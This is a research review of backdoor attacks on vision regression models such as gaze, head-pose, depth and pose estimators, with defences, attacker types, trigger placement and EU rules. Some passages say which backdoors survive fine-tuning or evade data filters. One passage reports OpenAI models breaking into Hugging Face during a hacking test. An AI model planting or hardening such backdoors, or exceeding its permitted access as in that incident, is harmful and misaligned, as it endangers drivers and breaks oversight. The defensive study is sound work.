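Du and colleagues repair a model with the generator from their detector, which has learned to add something like the attacker's trigger to any image. They apply it to every image in the clean reference set and keep the true labels. If *x*′ is the altered version of image *x*, further training then minimises

Σ |*f*(*x*) − *y*| + Σ |*f*(*x*′) − *y*|

The first sum keeps the model accurate on clean images. The second penalises the model whenever the recovered trigger changes its output, which is why this kind of repair is called unlearning. The repair takes 300 training steps, each with 50 clean and 50 altered images. It therefore uses each of the 4,500 reference images of MPIIFaceGaze about three times clean and three times altered.

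Searching for the trigger takes 12 minutes, and the repair takes another 100 seconds. Both happen before the model is installed, so they don't slow it down in use.

The table gives the error on triggered inputs, measured against the true gaze. The last attack hides a line of text in each image as faint noise.

| Attack | MPIIFaceGaze, before repair | MPIIFaceGaze, after | GazeCapture, before repair | GazeCapture, after |
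|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 14.8° | 3.59° | 20.0° | 3.65° |
| Input-aware | 14.4° | 3.50° | 10.6° | 3.77° |
| "Clean label" | 15.4° | 2.51° | 9.85° | 3.20° |
| WaNet | 15.9° | 3.29° | 9.55° | 3.66° |
| Hidden text | 14.4° | 4.12° | 19.4° | 3.90° |

The repair also worked on head pose, where the error fell from 25.2° to 1.10° on Biwi and from 22.8° to 2.71° on Pandora.

Repair doesn't fully restore accuracy on triggered images. Before repair, the first four MPIIFaceGaze models had errors of 1.82° to 2.61° on clean images. After repair, their errors on triggered images were still 0.7° to 1.2° higher than that. Du and colleagues don't report the error on clean images after repair, so it is unknown how much accuracy the repair sacrifices there. If the loss is small, a buyer could repair every model without waiting for the detector's result, and the detector's false alarms would matter much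 less.

A model with two triggers may need two repairs, because the generator searches for a single change that moves all outputs close together and may find only one of the triggers. The buyer could run the search again on the repaired model, but Du and colleagues leave defence against several triggers to future work.

### Fine-tuning without the trigger

Plain fine-tuning continues training on the clean reference set alone and needs no search. In 2024, Du and colleagues compared it with their own repair method and two pruning methods on one gaze model attacked with WaNet.

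| Method | Attack error | Triggered-input error |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.31° | 15.90° |
| ANP | 4.92° | 13.13° |
| Fine-pruning | 6.68° | 16.82° |
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.96° | 4.32° |
| DRMGuard (unlearning) | 15.36° | 3.29° |

Plain fine-tuning achieved about 92% of DRMGuard's reduction in error on triggered inputs. The 1° gap between them comes from a single model, and Surdykowski's two gaze models with identical settings differed by more than that on clean images. The comparison shows that both methods work on this model, but it is weak evidence that recovering the trigger is worth the effort.

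The reference images contain no trigger, so the training loss is the same whether or not the model responds to the trigger. Plain fine-tuning probably weakens the backdoor as a side effect, because the weights that carry it change as the model adjusts to the reference images. A backdoor triggered by WaNet's faint warp may be easier to remove this way than one triggered by a red square or a strip of tape, but this is a guess, because Du and colleagues report plain fine-tuning only for WaNet.

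### Why pruning does badly

Pruning switches off neurons that seem to be responsible for the backdoor. Fine-pruning picks neurons that are nearly inactive on clean images, on the theory that the attacker has used the network's spare capacity. ANP picks neurons where a small disturbance most increases the model's errors.

Both methods assume that a few neurons carry the backdoor. That can be true in a classifier, but a constant-target backdoor in a regression model acts through the whole feature vector. Suppose the trigger shifts the output by 15° and all 512 features of a ResNet-18 contribute equally to that shift. Switching off 51 of them reduces the shift by only 1.5° and removes a tenth of the features the model uses to estimate gaze on ordinary faces.

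Fine-pruning moved the model's outputs on triggered inputs further from the attacker's target, raising the attack error from 1.31° to 6.68°. It did not bring them closer to the correct values, as the error on triggered inputs also rose.

The test of fine-pruning may also have been unfair. The original method prunes a network and then fine-tunes it, but Du and colleagues describe only the pruning step. Had they fine-tuned the pruned model, it would probably not have done so much worse than fine-tuning alone. In 2025 they added two more methods to the comparison. RNP, which also prunes, did poorly. NAD, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to train the original, also fell short of their own repair.

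### The tape test after repair

Du and colleagues also repaired the model that responds to white tape and tested it on the same four people. The table gives the average distance between the estimated gaze and the attacker's target, which is straight ahead.

| Participant | With tape, before repair | With tape, after repair | Without tape, before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71° | 15.9° | 17.1° |
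| 2 | 1.07° | 16.6° | 18.9° |
| 3 | 0.98° | 10.3° | 11.2° |
| 4 | 1.17° | 7.6° | 9.77° |

These figures don't measure whether the estimates were right. A model that placed every gaze 16° from the target in the wrong direction would score as well as one that tracked the eyes. The plotted estimates are more reassuring. They form four clusters that match the four corners of the monitor where the red square appeared, so the repaired model was evidently following the eyes again, at least roughly. Du and colleagues knew where the square was, so with the position of each head they could have calculated the true gaze and reported the error.

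If the repair were perfect and the participants behaved identically each time, the last two columns would match, but the repaired model's estimates were 0.9° to 2.3° closer to the target for all four people. The tape may still shift the estimates slightly, the repair may have moved all estimates towards the centre, with or without tape, or people may have sat a little further from the screen. A recording of the repaired model without tape would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

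### A shift that changed direction

*6DAttack* reports a much worse outcome for object pose. The researchers took a model trained on the LINEMOD dataset with 5% of the images poisoned and retrained it on various amounts of clean data. On triggered images, the estimated pose moved away from the attacker's offset but not back to the true pose. A consistent error in a different direction remained, and the attack success rate did not fall.

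That success rate can hide a partial repair. It counts every pose that is clearly wrong, so a defence that reduced an error from 20 cm to 10 cm would not lower it. The attacker also had little precise control over the pose before retraining. With 5% of the images poisoned, the LINEMOD models in the paper's main tests predicted the target pose for only 4% to 21% of triggered images.

Even so, one might expect an offset attack to leave a lasting error. Suppose again that the trigger adds a fixed vector *v* to the features and so shifts every output by a fixed amount. Fine-tuning changes the last layer's weights and the earlier layers that produce *v*, so the shift in each output changes by a different amount and the combined shift points in a new direction. But clean images never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't push the shift towards zero. A constant-target backdoor also has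 to cancel the information about each face, and if fine-tuning disturbs that cancellation, the output starts to depend on the true gaze again.

This argument is only a hypothesis, and it fits the pose model loosely because a geometric program may compute the final pose from the network's outputs. The result could also be due to the trigger, a solid object in the scene, which a network may retain more firmly than a faint warp. Too few retraining steps or too small a learning rate would also leave any backdoor in place, and the paper doesn't say how long the retraining lasted. Isolating the effect of the target would require fine-tuning two gaze models backdoored with the same trigger, one with a constant target and one with an offset.

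Unlearning doesn't depend on the kind of target, because it only needs images with the trigger and their true labels. The difficulty with an offset attack is finding the trigger. If investigators found a suspicious sticker on a machine after an accident, they could photograph it in many scenes and train the model to ignore it.

### Light treatment in the attack papers

Guo and colleagues tried two repairs on their four backdoored depth models. They fine-tuned each model for five rounds, compared with 20 in the original training, and separately pruned 10% of each. Neither repair made the attack less effective. This fits the idea that fine-tuning works best against backdoors whose target output is constant, since this one alters only part of the depth map and the rest still depends on the scene. But the trigger was also a conspicuous white patch, trained to work in many conditions, which could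 explain the result equally well.

Sun and colleagues say that their attack on crowd counting remains effective against pruning, fine-pruning and ANP. The same kinds of defense did badly on gaze.

Such tests show that a backdoor survives a standard, fairly mild use of a general-purpose defence, but not that it would survive longer fine-tuning or a repair designed for the task. Researchers who present an attack have little reason to tune the defences against it, just as Du and colleagues had little reason to tune competing methods. Neither *6DAttack* nor the depth paper tried unlearning with a recovered trigger. The scanpath study *Follow My Eyes* tried an adapted version of SecureGaze without success, but its attacks also avoid a fixed output.

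### Finding poisoned images before training

A developer who trains a model on public data can inspect the images. Two well-known methods do this for classifiers, one class at a time. Activation clustering splits the feature vectors of all images with a given label, such as "speed limit", into two groups. If the images with that label include stop signs with a sticker, these tend to form a small group of their own. Spectral methods find the direction in which the feature vectors of a class vary most and discard the images that lie furthest along it.

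Gaze labels have no classes, but a developer could sort images into windows of similar labels. In a constant-target attack, all the poisoned images would fall into one window. If an attacker poisoned 5% of the 36,000 training images in MPIIFaceGaze, and about 12% of the clean images had labels within 5° of the target, that window would contain roughly 4,100 clean images and 1,800 poisoned ones. The poisoned images should be easy to find because a constant-target trigger makes their feature vectors point in nearly the same direction.

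An offset attack would spread the same 1,800 images over all the windows, so they would make up about 5% of each. Their features might still share a common component, so a method that pooled the windows could perhaps find them. The gaze, depth and object pose papers test neither version.

A developer could also check the labels by training a small model on trusted images and looking for training labels that differ from its estimates by more than, say, 10°. This should find many of the poisoned images in the main gaze attacks, where the false labels are about 15° off on average, but not those in the "clean label" attack.

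Zhang and colleagues tested data screening on their body pose attacks. They used a measure that responds differently to triggered and clean images, removed the suspicious ones and retrained the models from scratch. Accuracy on clean images stayed about the same, but the attacks weakened only slightly. The researchers attribute this to how few poisoned images the attack needs. They used 100, and a few that escape the filter can still do damage.

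Coster's head pose experiments suggest that a filter could remove 90% of the images carrying the trigger and still leave enough for the backdoor to work. If 10% of the images carry the trigger and the filter discards no clean images, about 1.1% of the remaining images still carry it. In those experiments, 1% was enough to steer the output to within half a degree of the target. Li and colleagues' pricing backdoor also survived, though weakened, after they deleted 91% of the mislabelled samples.

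The attacker can also make the labels harder to spot. The landscape attack on body pose gives all 100 poisoned images the same label, which a check for duplicates would reveal. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried giving each image its own landscape skeleton. This was less effective, probably because the network had to learn the common pattern from only 100 different examples.

### Guarantees against poisoned data

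A certified defence limits how far poisoned images can change an output, whatever the trigger, without trying to detect them. Hammoudeh and Lowd have developed defences of this type for regression. The basic idea is to divide the training data into *k* separate parts, train one model on each, and use the median of their outputs. An attacker who alters *m* images can affect at most *m* of the models.

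Suppose nine honest models would estimate a driver's gaze at 26°, 27° and so on up to 34°, so the median is 30°. An attacker who controls any two of them can move the median only as far as 28° or 32°, even if both models output 0°. In general, an attacker who controls *m* of *k* models can move the median by at most *m* places in the sorted list, and can't move it outside the range of the honest outputs if *m* is less than half of *k*.

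The drawback is that the method needs many models. Against 1,800 poisoned images in MPIIFaceGaze, this simple version would need more than 3,600 models, each trained on about ten images. Against 100 poisoned images in COCO, the largest of the body pose datasets, it would need at least 201 models, each trained on some 620 images. Models trained on so little data would disagree widely even without poisoning, which would make the guarantee almost worthless. The method suits a developer who fears a handful of bad images in a very large collection, but it doesn't help a buyer who receives a finished model, because the supplier controls all the training.

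### Checking images as they arrive

STRIP is a run-time check for classifiers. It lays other pictures over the incoming image and looks at the class probabilities. A clean stop sign under a picture of a dog confuses the classifier, which spreads its probability over several classes. A trigger that remains visible through the overlay keeps the probability on the attacker's class. STRIP measures the difference by the entropy of the probabilities *p*ᵢ:

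−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Four classes at 25% each give an entropy of 2, and one class at 100% gives 0. An unusually low entropy suggests a trigger.

A plain regression model has no class probabilities, which is why Guo and colleagues consider STRIP inapplicable to depth estimation. The nearest substitute would be to measure how much the outputs vary. A program could blend the driver's face with each of 20 others and raise an alarm if the estimated gaze hardly changed. This might catch a backdoor that gives the same gaze whenever a strip of tape is present. It would probably miss an offset attack, whose outputs vary as much as clean ones, and it might miss a faint warp, which the blending could erase. Clean images could also cause false alarms, because a model given two overlaid pairs of eyes may default to a common answer such as straight ahead.

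Du and colleagues reject run-time checks for gaze because of the added computation. One estimate takes 12 milliseconds on their desktop computer, so estimates for 20 blends would take 240 milliseconds if run one after another. A camera that takes 25 images per second leaves 40 milliseconds for each. But a trigger such as tape stays in view for a long time, so one check per second might be enough and would use about a quarter of the computer's time. The smaller computer in a car would need longer.

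Purification tries to remove the trigger instead of detecting it. Zhang and colleagues passed every test image through a purifier, a program trained on extra clean data to filter out triggers and keep the rest of the picture. This weakened the body pose attacks, but it also made the models less accurate on clean images, which have to be purified too because the defender doesn't know which images have a trigger. They also object that guaranteeing clean data for the purifier takes as much effort as guaranteeing it for the pose model. That seems too pessimistic if the purifier can learn from a few thousand images, since checking those would take less work than checking the roughly 125,000 in COCO.

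Simple image compression was a worse defense for depth models. When Guo and colleagues compressed images containing the trigger to 60% of their original quality, the attack still worked, and the models' normal accuracy dropped considerably. Compression mainly discards fine detail, which depth models need but a plain white trigger patch hardly contains.

For body pose, Zhang and colleagues suggest running a separate person detector first. If the detector finds a pedestrian but the pose model returns a dot or a landscape skeleton, the mismatch shows that something is wrong. The detector would add computation, and an attacker might put a backdoor in it as well.

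## How likely is such an attack outside the laboratory?

No confirmed case of a backdoor in a deployed vision model seems to be public. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a review of automated-vehicle testing, reported that no poisoning attack on such vehicles was known from the media or earlier research. Nothing since then appears to contradict this, but that is less certain without a full check of incident databases, security advisories and news reports.

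The review sorts attacks into four levels. First-level attacks target the kind of AI used in cars, but on a task unrelated to driving. Second-level attacks target a task relevant to driving, third-level attacks are tested on a vehicle or testbed, and fourth-level attacks affect a car on the road. Of the six entries for poisoning and backdoor attacks, five are at the second level and one, an attack on lane detection, is at the third.

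### What the lack of cases is worth

An incident database can include a backdoor only if somebody has noticed a failure and recognised its cause. A driver whose distraction warning fails to sound gets no sign of the failure and so has nothing to report. The AI Incident Database, whose entries come from journalists, users and researchers, held 1,130 incidents at the end of 2024, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025).

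The US research organisation MITRE runs a much smaller database of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS. As of 2025 it had accepted only 31 case studies in five years, according to the security company Trend Micro. An early list of its cases, the *Case Studies Page*, has eleven entries, two of them about poisoning. One concerns Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the other VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. Neither is a vision model, but both took in material from the public, so working systems do get poisoned where anyone can contribute.

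Investigators might not recognise a backdoor after a crash either. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* notes that investigators often need the manufacturer's help to read a car's data, that the designs are proprietary and that many investigators lack training in automated systems. Even with all the data, they would see what looked like an ordinary vision error unless somebody thought to repeat the scene with and without the trigger. According to the review, people generally assume that real failures of vision systems are accidents. That assumption is probably right, but it means few would look for a trigger.

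The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent, visible attacks, such as many cars swerving at the same billboard, but it is almost no evidence against backdoors that nobody has triggered yet.

### Where models and data come from

Gaze developers can use pre-trained models as well as public datasets. Du and colleagues describe such models as readily available on GitHub, where companies, research institutes and individuals publish them. Developers also often outsource training. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* says that GitHub and Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, host models with minimal vetting. TrendAI sells security products, so it has an interest in stressing the risk. The number of commercial products that contain such models seems to be unknown.

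Less is publicly known about driving models. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* says the AI components in cars are likely to be proprietary. A carmaker that records its own data is less exposed to tampering by strangers, but its employees and contractors still have access to the data.

An outsider who publishes a poisoned dataset can't control how a developer uses it. If a developer adds 5,000 poisoned images to 500,000 clean ones, about 1% of the total carries the trigger. That was enough for precise control in Coster's head pose experiments. With two million clean images, the share falls to 0.25%, and at that level Coster's attack was much less precise.

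The likelihood of an attack also depends on how the labels are made. Gaze labels usually come from the position of a dot that the participant has to look at, so there may be no human labeller to bribe. People have to mark body keypoints and lane markings, and developers often pay contractors or crowd workers to do this. The Israeli research institute INSS (2026) lists crowdsourced labelling and insiders together as a route for data poisoning.

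But a labeller normally can't edit the images. To plant a backdoor, they would have to choose an object that already appears in some of the images, such as a particular hat, and mislabel those images. Someone who labels 1% of a dataset of 125,000 images sees 1,250. If one image in 200 contains the hat, they could mislabel only about six, far fewer than the 100 that Zhang and colleagues used to attack body pose models.

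### Malicious files and malicious weights

News reports about "backdoored models" often concern malicious code in the model file rather than a backdoor in the weights. Some file formats can contain code that runs when somebody loads the file. This code can steal passwords or give an attacker control of the computer, regardless of how the model processes images. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, so the file opens safely and a malware scanner does not detect the backdoor.

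Malicious code and backdoors in a model's weights require different protections. A file format that stores only numbers keeps out malicious code but not a backdoor in the weights. A digital signature shows that nobody has changed a file since the publisher signed it, which doesn't help if the publisher planted the backdoor. An attacker can also combine the two kinds of attack, as Costales and colleagues did when they used access to a running computer to overwrite a steering network's weights.

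The attackers who broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its servers, and from there reached other internal systems, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI has said that its models carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking abilities.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with public models or datasets. According to its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they accessed five customer datasets apparently related to the test's solutions, and no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. However, the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the attackers obtained write permissions inside the company. The investigation found no unauthorised software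 change, which is reassuring, but that finding depends on how complete the records were.

The incident shows that a break-in at one company could let an attacker reach many developers, though it is not a case of a backdoored model. If an intruder replaced a popular gaze model with a backdoored version, anyone with an earlier copy could discover the change by comparing the files. But there would be no clean copy to compare if the model already had a backdoor when its supplier first uploaded it.

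Trend Micro's contribution to ATLAS describes another way to replace a model, through container registries, which store packaged software for automatic installation. According to PromptRiskDB's summary, many real registries were badly configured and let outsiders upload files. In the hypothetical attack, an attacker could upload an altered model under the original's name and version tag, and a company's automated systems might then install it.

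### Surviving the buyer's changes

A backdoor planted through the training data forms while the developer trains the model, so it may not have to survive any later training. A backdoor in a downloaded model often has to survive fine-tuning on the buyer's own images. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning removed most of a gaze backdoor but left backdoors in object pose and depth models working.

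Some evidence also comes from robots. *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks*, by VicOne, which sells security products, cites a 2025 study, BadVLA, in which backdoors survived fine-tuning in models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. These models are much larger than a typical gaze model.

Some buyers keep the downloaded layers unchanged and train only a new last layer. The attacker then loses control of the exact output. Suppose the trigger gives every face nearly the same feature vector *h*\*. With new weights *w*′ⱼ and a new constant *b*′ⱼ, the output becomes

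*y*ⱼ = *w*′ⱼ · *h*\* + *b*′ⱼ

This number is still the same for every face, but it depends on the buyer's training. A backdoor meant to make drivers seem to look straight ahead might instead make them seem to look at the passenger seat, which would set off the alarm rather than silence it. This follows from the formula, but nobody appears to have tested it on a gaze model.

Before installing a model in a car or phone, engineers often compress it, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. Nobody seems to have tested how this rounding affects these backdoors either. It would probably not remove a strong one, because rounding coarse enough to undo a shift of 15° would also spoil gaze estimates that must be accurate to 2° or 3°.

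### Four kinds of attacker

| Attacker | What this person or firm can alter | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Outside poisoner | Images and labels in a public dataset | The developer may not use the data or may mix it with much more |
| Labelling contractor | The labels of some images | Can't add a trigger to the images |
| Model supplier | Training data, training procedure and weights | The buyer's fine-tuning, and blame if somebody finds the backdoor |
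| Insider | Possibly everything, up to the final release | Colleagues' checks and records of who changed what |

An outsider who poisons a dataset runs the least risk but can't choose the victim, and the dataset may end up in a student project instead of a car. A supplier has far more control, and one who uploads a free model under a false name has little reputation to lose. But a carmaker is more likely to buy from a known company, which would risk its business by planting a backdoor.

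An insider is in the best position to plant a backdoor, because they know the camera, the training process and the tests, and may be able to replace the model after the last check. Insiders also have easier ways to sabotage a product, such as changing the angle at which a distraction alarm sounds. A colleague who reads the code could spot that change, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's millions of weights.

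### Getting the trigger in front of the camera

The attack is easiest if the person in front of the camera wants it to work. A 15-year-old at an age check or a student in an online exam would gladly wear a trigger, and whoever planted the backdoor could charge them to learn what the trigger is. A driver who finds distraction warnings annoying might wear one too.

An attack on an unwilling driver is much harder. The attacker can't easily put tape on a stranger's cheek, and a sticker on the headrest might do nothing, because many gaze models take only a crop of the face as input. The trigger would have to be something the victim already wears, such as a certain model of glasses, and the attack would then also affect other people who wear the same thing.

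Du and colleagues also mention a commercial motive. Companies use gaze estimation to measure which advertisements and products people look at, and a backdoor could make some appear more popular than they are. Here too, the shoppers would have to wear the trigger without knowing it.

An attacker can more easily show a trigger to cameras that face the road. The attacker can put a patch on the back of a car, place cones beside a lane or rent a billboard, though the trigger has to work from the right distance and in that day's weather.

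### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent and detect attacks that manipulate the training data or pre-trained components, and to deal with their effects. It doesn't prescribe a particular test. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that watches students for cheating during exams, the example Gulyás uses for head pose.

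The EU has postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as exam monitoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Most of the EU AI Act, including Article 15, doesn't apply directly to vehicles, but the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

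UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity applies to new cars in the EU. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each vehicle type, including those from suppliers, and test whether their protections work. The regulation's list of threats includes software manipulated before an update, which would fit a backdoored model. It doesn't mention poisoned training data.

NIST's taxonomy describes backdoor attacks in more detail than either law, but it is voluntary guidance. None of the three documents requires a backdoor test for regression models. Technical standards for the AI Act could add such a requirement.

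*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* recommends that auditors check every production model for backdoors. It suggests using several detection methods because none is conclusive. The auditors would also need confidential access to the model. The review adds that many available audit tools focus on image classification. An auditor of a gaze or steering model would therefore have few tools to choose from, and the detector by Du and colleagues probably misses offset attacks.

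### Simpler attacks

An attacker who wants to fool a camera usually has easier options than a backdoor. A teenager can ask an older friend to take the age check. MITRE reports that an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system caused losses of over $77 million. This is probably the case that the *Case Studies Page* lists as a camera hijack, in which attackers need no backdoor because they feed the software their own pictures instead of the camera's. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* also finds that ordinary security flaws seem to be more common in practice than attacks on the AI itself.

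A backdoor's main advantage for an attacker is that one model can reach many machines. VicOne describes a scenario in which this could happen with robots. A flaw listed as CVE-2026-1442 exposes the encryption keys that protect a manufacturer's software updates, so an attacker could build an update that contains a backdoored model and still passes the integrity checks. VicOne doesn't describe a case in which this happened.

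Reaching many machines is of little use if the attacker has to place a trigger in front of each one. A trigger that occurs by itself, like the mud described earlier, avoids this work, but the developer's tests may reveal it. Suppose a trigger turns up on one trip in 100,000, and a developer tests the model on 10,000 trips. The trigger has about a 90% chance of never appearing in the tests. If a million cars with this model each make two trips a day, the trigger will appear about 20 times a day.

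Not all 20 would end in an accident, but they could form a pattern that monitoring might reveal. EU rules for automated driving systems already include collecting safety data from vehicles in use. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden for years would need a rarer trigger and would have to place it deliberately. A roadside trigger can still reach many cars. If 50,000 cars a day pass a billboard and 2% of them run the backdoored model, one picture on the billboard exposes 1,000 cars on the first day.
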